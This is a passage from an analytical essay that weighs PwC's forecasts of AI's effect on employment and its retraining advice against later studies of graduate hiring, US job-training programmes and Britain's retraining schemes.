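National surveys show a smaller effect than the payroll data. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the official American household survey for June to August 2026 and found that recent graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The result was the same when people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed were included. The two studies can both be right, since a graduate who fails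 to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop is still employed. But AI had not produced a visible surge in graduate unemployment by the summer of 2026.

Other hiring studies also mostly find that junior workers have fared worse. According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that American firms adopting AI had cut early-career hiring by 22% from 2023. They called this seniority-biased change because it divides workers by seniority rather than education. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar slowdown in junior hiring at exposed British firms, but also cites Danish and American studies that found no discernible effect on overall employment.

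### What PwC found in 2026

PwC's recent work no longer treats graduate occupations as one safe group. Its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) analyses more than a billion job advertisements and divides exposed jobs by what AI leaves for people to do. In "professionalised" jobs, such as radiology and recruitment, AI takes over the simpler tasks and the remaining work needs more expertise. In "democratised" jobs, such as software developer and finance manager, AI takes over the harder tasks. Democratised jobs make up 52% of advertised jobs, and professionalised jobs make up 22%. Between 2018 and 2025, advertisements grew by 17% for democratised jobs and 39% for professionalised ones.

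PwC also counted job advertisements in Canada, Singapore, the UK and the US that asked for no more than two years' experience. Their number has grown since 2012 in most occupations but has levelled off in the most exposed quarter. PwC cautions in a note under the chart that "this is not to say AI is causing these impacts", since other shocks or features of these occupations may have contributed. About 73% of the advertisements are American, so the result is better evidence about the US than about the other three countries.

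PwC found that some American entry-level roles in the most exposed quarter were still growing. Between 2019 and 2025, advertisements rose by 35% for roles that had begun to require skills once typical of senior staff, such as managing people, and fell by 10% for the rest. PwC advises young workers to learn such skills quickly.

The figures are a weak basis for that advice. PwC counts a skill as new to an occupation if more than 10 entry-level advertisements mentioned it in 2025 and no more than five did in 2019. A skill passes that test more easily in an occupation with a growing number of advertisements, even if employers' requirements haven't changed, so the growth may partly explain the new skills rather than the reverse.

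Many employers expect the pressure on junior staff to continue. In PwC's latest survey of chief executives, 49% thought AI would reduce their hiring of junior workers over the next three years, and 12% thought the same of senior workers.

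## What did PwC conclude about skills and retraining, and does it follow?

In 2018, PwC worried more about workers with little education than about graduates looking for a first office job. It expected automation to harm less educated people more, and it mainly recommended investing more in training throughout working life.

### What PwC advised

PwC wanted vocational training that people keep up to date throughout their careers, and more teaching of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), where it thought the UK and the US lagged behind countries such as South Korea. It also wanted training in softer skills such as creativity, problem solving and flexibility. Truck drivers, for example, could retrain for service jobs where demand is high and human contact matters. PwC favoured degree apprenticeships, which combine work with study, and said they should be open to mature students.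 Older workers would need retraining and help finding suitable jobs. PwC admitted that working out which skills people will need is much harder than calling for more training.

Training is of little use without vacancies, so PwC also asked governments to keep demand in the economy high by investing in housing and infrastructure. PwC argued that more construction would create jobs in the short to medium term, even though machines may eventually do much of the building work.

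For people who could not adapt, PwC proposed spending some of the extra tax revenue from automation on stronger safety nets. It was wary of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. It thought a generous payment might be unaffordable or discourage work, while a small one would protect nobody. PwC preferred to gather evidence from pilot schemes, perhaps with payments conditional on activities such as working, studying or caring for relatives. It also suggested a lifelong learning fund that each person could draw on. It doubted the case for Bill Gates's proposed tax on robots, because other labour-saving technologies face no such tax.

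PwC asked employers to redesign their training around digital and softer skills and to give temporary support to workers who lose out. Its policy chapter gives no costs for these measures and cites no evaluations of earlier training schemes.

### Would there be jobs to retrain for?

PwC predicted in its press release that new jobs would broadly offset the losses, "provided increased investment is made in retraining". Hawksworth and his colleague Yuval Fertig worked out figures for the UK in PwC's *What will be the net impact of AI and related technologies* (July 2018). They compared displacement, the loss of existing jobs to machines, with the income effect, in which automation cuts firms' costs, competition forces them to lower prices, customers can afford more, and firms hire people to meet the extra demand.

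Hawksworth and Fertig estimated displacement by multiplying the 30% of British jobs at high risk by two thirds, to allow for economic, legal and organisational barriers. That gave 20%, or 7.0 million jobs by 2037. To estimate the income effect, they projected output growth of 1.93% a year and attributed 46% of it, or 0.89% a year, to AI. They assumed that jobs would grow at this 0.89% rate, which adds about 20%, or 7.2 million jobs, over 20 years.

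| Sector | Jobs created | Jobs displaced | Net effect | Net number of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and social work | 34% | 12% | +22% | +955,000 |
| Professional, scientific and technical | 33% | 18% | +16% | +484,000 |
| Education | 12% | 5% | +6% | +187,000 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 26% | 28% | −3% | −127,000 |
| Transport and storage | 17% | 38% | −22% | −387,000 |
| Manufacturing | 5% | 30% | −25% | −681,000 |
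| All sectors | 20% | 20% | 0% | +169,000 |

(Some net figures differ by a point because of rounding.)

On these figures, retraining drivers for health and care jobs makes sense. But the large gain in health depends mostly on past trends. PwC projected that output would grow by 3.17% a year in health and 0.67% in manufacturing, largely because health had grown faster in the past. It attributed 46% of the growth in health and 36% of the growth in manufacturing to AI, so the two sectors differ much less in AI's share of growth than in their growth rates.

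The overall balance is just as sensitive to assumptions. Multiplying by two thirds was a judgement, and without that step the calculation gives a net loss of about 3.3 million jobs. The pessimistic scenario in PwC's *UK Economic Outlook* (2018) shows the same loss, a 9% fall in employment. In the optimistic scenario, employment rises by 11%, or 3.7 million jobs. With a range that wide, the central gain of 169,000 is "virtually negligible", as MIT Technology Review's *Future of Work* newsletter observed.

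The futurist David Wood (2018) questioned PwC's reasoning in *Serious questions over PwC’s report on the impact of AI on jobs*. He asked why firms would meet extra demand by hiring people if more automation were cheaper. He thought PwC had neglected the possibility of sudden advances in AI, and argued that the barriers behind the two-thirds adjustment could fall quickly, for instance if foreign competitors automated first.

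Wood's point about hiring exposes a real weakness. PwC assumed that the extra output would need as much labour per unit as output does today, while automation eliminated a fifth of existing work. If firms automated the extra work to the same extent, employment would be 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its present level, a loss of about 4%, or more than a million jobs. PwC's best defence is that earlier waves of technology did not cause lasting mass unemployment. That is a reason to expect new jobs, but not to expect them to offset the losses so closely.

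The calculation does not include retraining. The estimate would be the same if nobody retrained, so it cannot support the press release's claim that the balance depends on investment in training.

Wood concluded that society should put more effort into a new safety net than into training, the reverse of PwC's priorities. Whether this is right depends on how many jobs disappear, but a safety net would also help people for whom training does not work.

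### Does training make workers safer?

PwC based its case for training largely on the low risk among graduates. It also found that countries spending a larger share of GDP on education tend to have fewer jobs at high risk, particularly in Europe. Both findings are correlations. Graduates differ from other workers in many ways, and some would have found safer jobs without a degree. Even if the degree itself protects them, a few months of retraining at 45 may not do the same.

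In PwC's figures, most of the drop in automation risk comes with a degree, so they provide little support for training below degree level. Yet much of PwC's advice was about vocational training.

The model uses education as an input, so a truck driver who earned a degree and kept driving would probably get a lower estimated risk, even though a driverless truck could still replace them. Training protects this driver only if it leads to a different job, which depends on employers hiring for that job.

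### What happened to American trainees

The closest test of PwC's advice is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025). They studied people who left the main public job-training programme in the US, run under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, or its predecessor between 2012 and 2023. They matched each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help, had left in the same year, and had previously held a job in the same broad occupational group with similar AI exposure. The matching also accounted for age, sex, education and location. The final sample contained 108,215 matched periods of training, with earnings for three quarters before and after.

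Trainees from the more exposed half of occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than matched workers, a gain of about 14%. This was roughly 25% smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations. Trainees who aimed for highly exposed jobs gained about $1,040, 29% less than the average for exposed trainees. The most exposed jobs include customer service and office work, so this result doesn't show whether teaching people to use AI helps them.

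In a revised version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers had risen from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024. They attributed this mainly to moves into less exposed occupations. That supports PwC's idea of steering people towards work that is harder to automate, although the trainees were leaving jobs exposed to AI rather than jobs such as truck driving.

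The study has limits. Caseworkers helped decide who received training and may have chosen people who would have done better anyway. The researchers had occupation codes for only 22% of training periods, and they tracked earnings for less than a year afterwards. In the 2025 version, the gains came mostly from recent years, when employers were short of staff. Training might therefore help least when automation is destroying many jobs at once, which strengthens PwC's argument that governments must keep demand high as well.

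A second study of the same programme is less encouraging. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed about 23 million periods of participation. They scored a sample of these from −1 to 1, giving equal weight to changes in pay and changes in how routine the work was. The median was 0.01, or almost no change. About 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

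The two studies are compatible, because only about 5% of the people in the larger one received retraining. Most got lighter help, such as job search assistance. People who received formal training did somewhat better and those in apprenticeships did best, which fits PwC's preference for learning on the job. But Jacobs and Canedy had no comparison group, and people who obtain apprenticeships may have better prospects to begin with. Older participants did worse, and the study probably understates their difficulties because it leaves out people who had no earnings afterwards.

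Jacobs and Canedy also point out that randomised trials of earlier American programmes found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings. Random assignment guards against differences between trainees and non-trainees better than matching does, so the large gains that Hyman's team found need confirmation. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40% of participants end up in low-paid support jobs such as nursing assistant. A truck driver who followed PwC's advice could find work that is harder to automate but pays less.

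### Would the workers most at risk retrain?

In a 2018 press release, PwC cited a survey of 10,000 people worldwide in which 74% were ready to learn a new skill or retrain completely. In a 2019 survey, PwC asked roughly 2,000 British workers about specific sacrifices. PwC reported in its 2021 study for the government that 34% would not take evening classes if automation affected them. Among manual workers, whom PwC expected the Autonomy wave to affect most, the figure was 45%. Of all workers, 45% would accept a lower salary than in their previous job, compared with 56% of those aged 16 to 24.

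More than half of manual workers did not rule out evening classes, and those who ruled them out may have lacked time or money rather than been unwilling to learn. Even so, a scheme that relies on people to sign up could miss many of those at greatest risk.

### What became of Britain's retraining scheme?

PwC's report cited the National Retraining Scheme, which the British government had announced in November 2017, as an example of what was needed. The scheme was for working adults aged 24 and over with low to medium wages and no degree, much the same people PwC's advice was aimed at. The government promised £100 million over three years to develop it, with employers' and trade union bodies helping to oversee it.

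Its first service, Get Help to Retrain, was a website that suggested training and other jobs based on a person's skills. About 3,600 people in six areas had used it by October 2020, according to the Department for Education's *National Retraining Scheme* (2020). The government then merged the scheme into a new National Skills Fund and closed the website in November. FE Week reported in *Flagship retraining service scrapped after pilot flopped* that nobody knows whether users found training or work, because the site did not collect contact details.

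The scheme did produce useful research on why adults don't retrain. The Department for Education found that common obstacles were lack of interest or time, cost, childcare and feeling too old. Adults wanted a clear route to a better job. In a related pilot of subsidised courses, about a third of participants said the subsidy had not influenced them or they had not known about it. Some employers preferred to hire people who already had the skills, and earlier research had found that some feared trained staff would leave. PwC's appeal to employers did not address that fear.

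These findings influenced Skills Bootcamps, courses of about 12 to 16 weeks that end with a job interview. The government still funds them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment and Training*. The Adult Skills Fund fully or partly funds courses up to level 3 (the level of A-levels) for eligible adults in England, according to Parallel Parliament's *Adult Education and Lifelong Education*. According to UK Parliament's *Unemployment* (2026), the government also cites work coaches, work placements with training, and free online AI courses as support for workers displaced by AI. It hopes the online courses will reach 10 million workers by 2030.

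The nearest thing to PwC's lifelong learning fund is England's new Lifelong Learning Entitlement. Applications are open for courses that start from January 2027 (Student Loans Company, *Applications for the Lifelong Learning Entitlement (LLE) are now open*, 2026). But it is a loan, worth four years of university study (POST, *Lifelong learning and skills*, parliamentary briefing, 2026). It covers levels 4 to 6, from just above A-levels to a bachelor's degree (ministerial statement, Parallel Parliament, 2026). People with low education, who had the highest risk in PwC's estimates, will often need a lower qualification first.

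Provision at those lower levels has shrunk. Adults in England took 5.4 million publicly funded classroom courses in 2004–05 but 1.7 million in 2024–25, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) in *Adult education class*. The IFS expects total public spending on adult education and skills to be roughly flat in real terms between 2025–26 and 2028–29, whereas PwC had called for an increase. In October 2026 the government restored a fund for learning through trade unions (Chowen, 2026, *Budget 2026*). The same month, a parliamentary inquiry found that colleges and other providers were turning adults away because of inflexible funding and eligibility rules (Patel, 2026, *Providers turning adult learners away because of funding constraints*).
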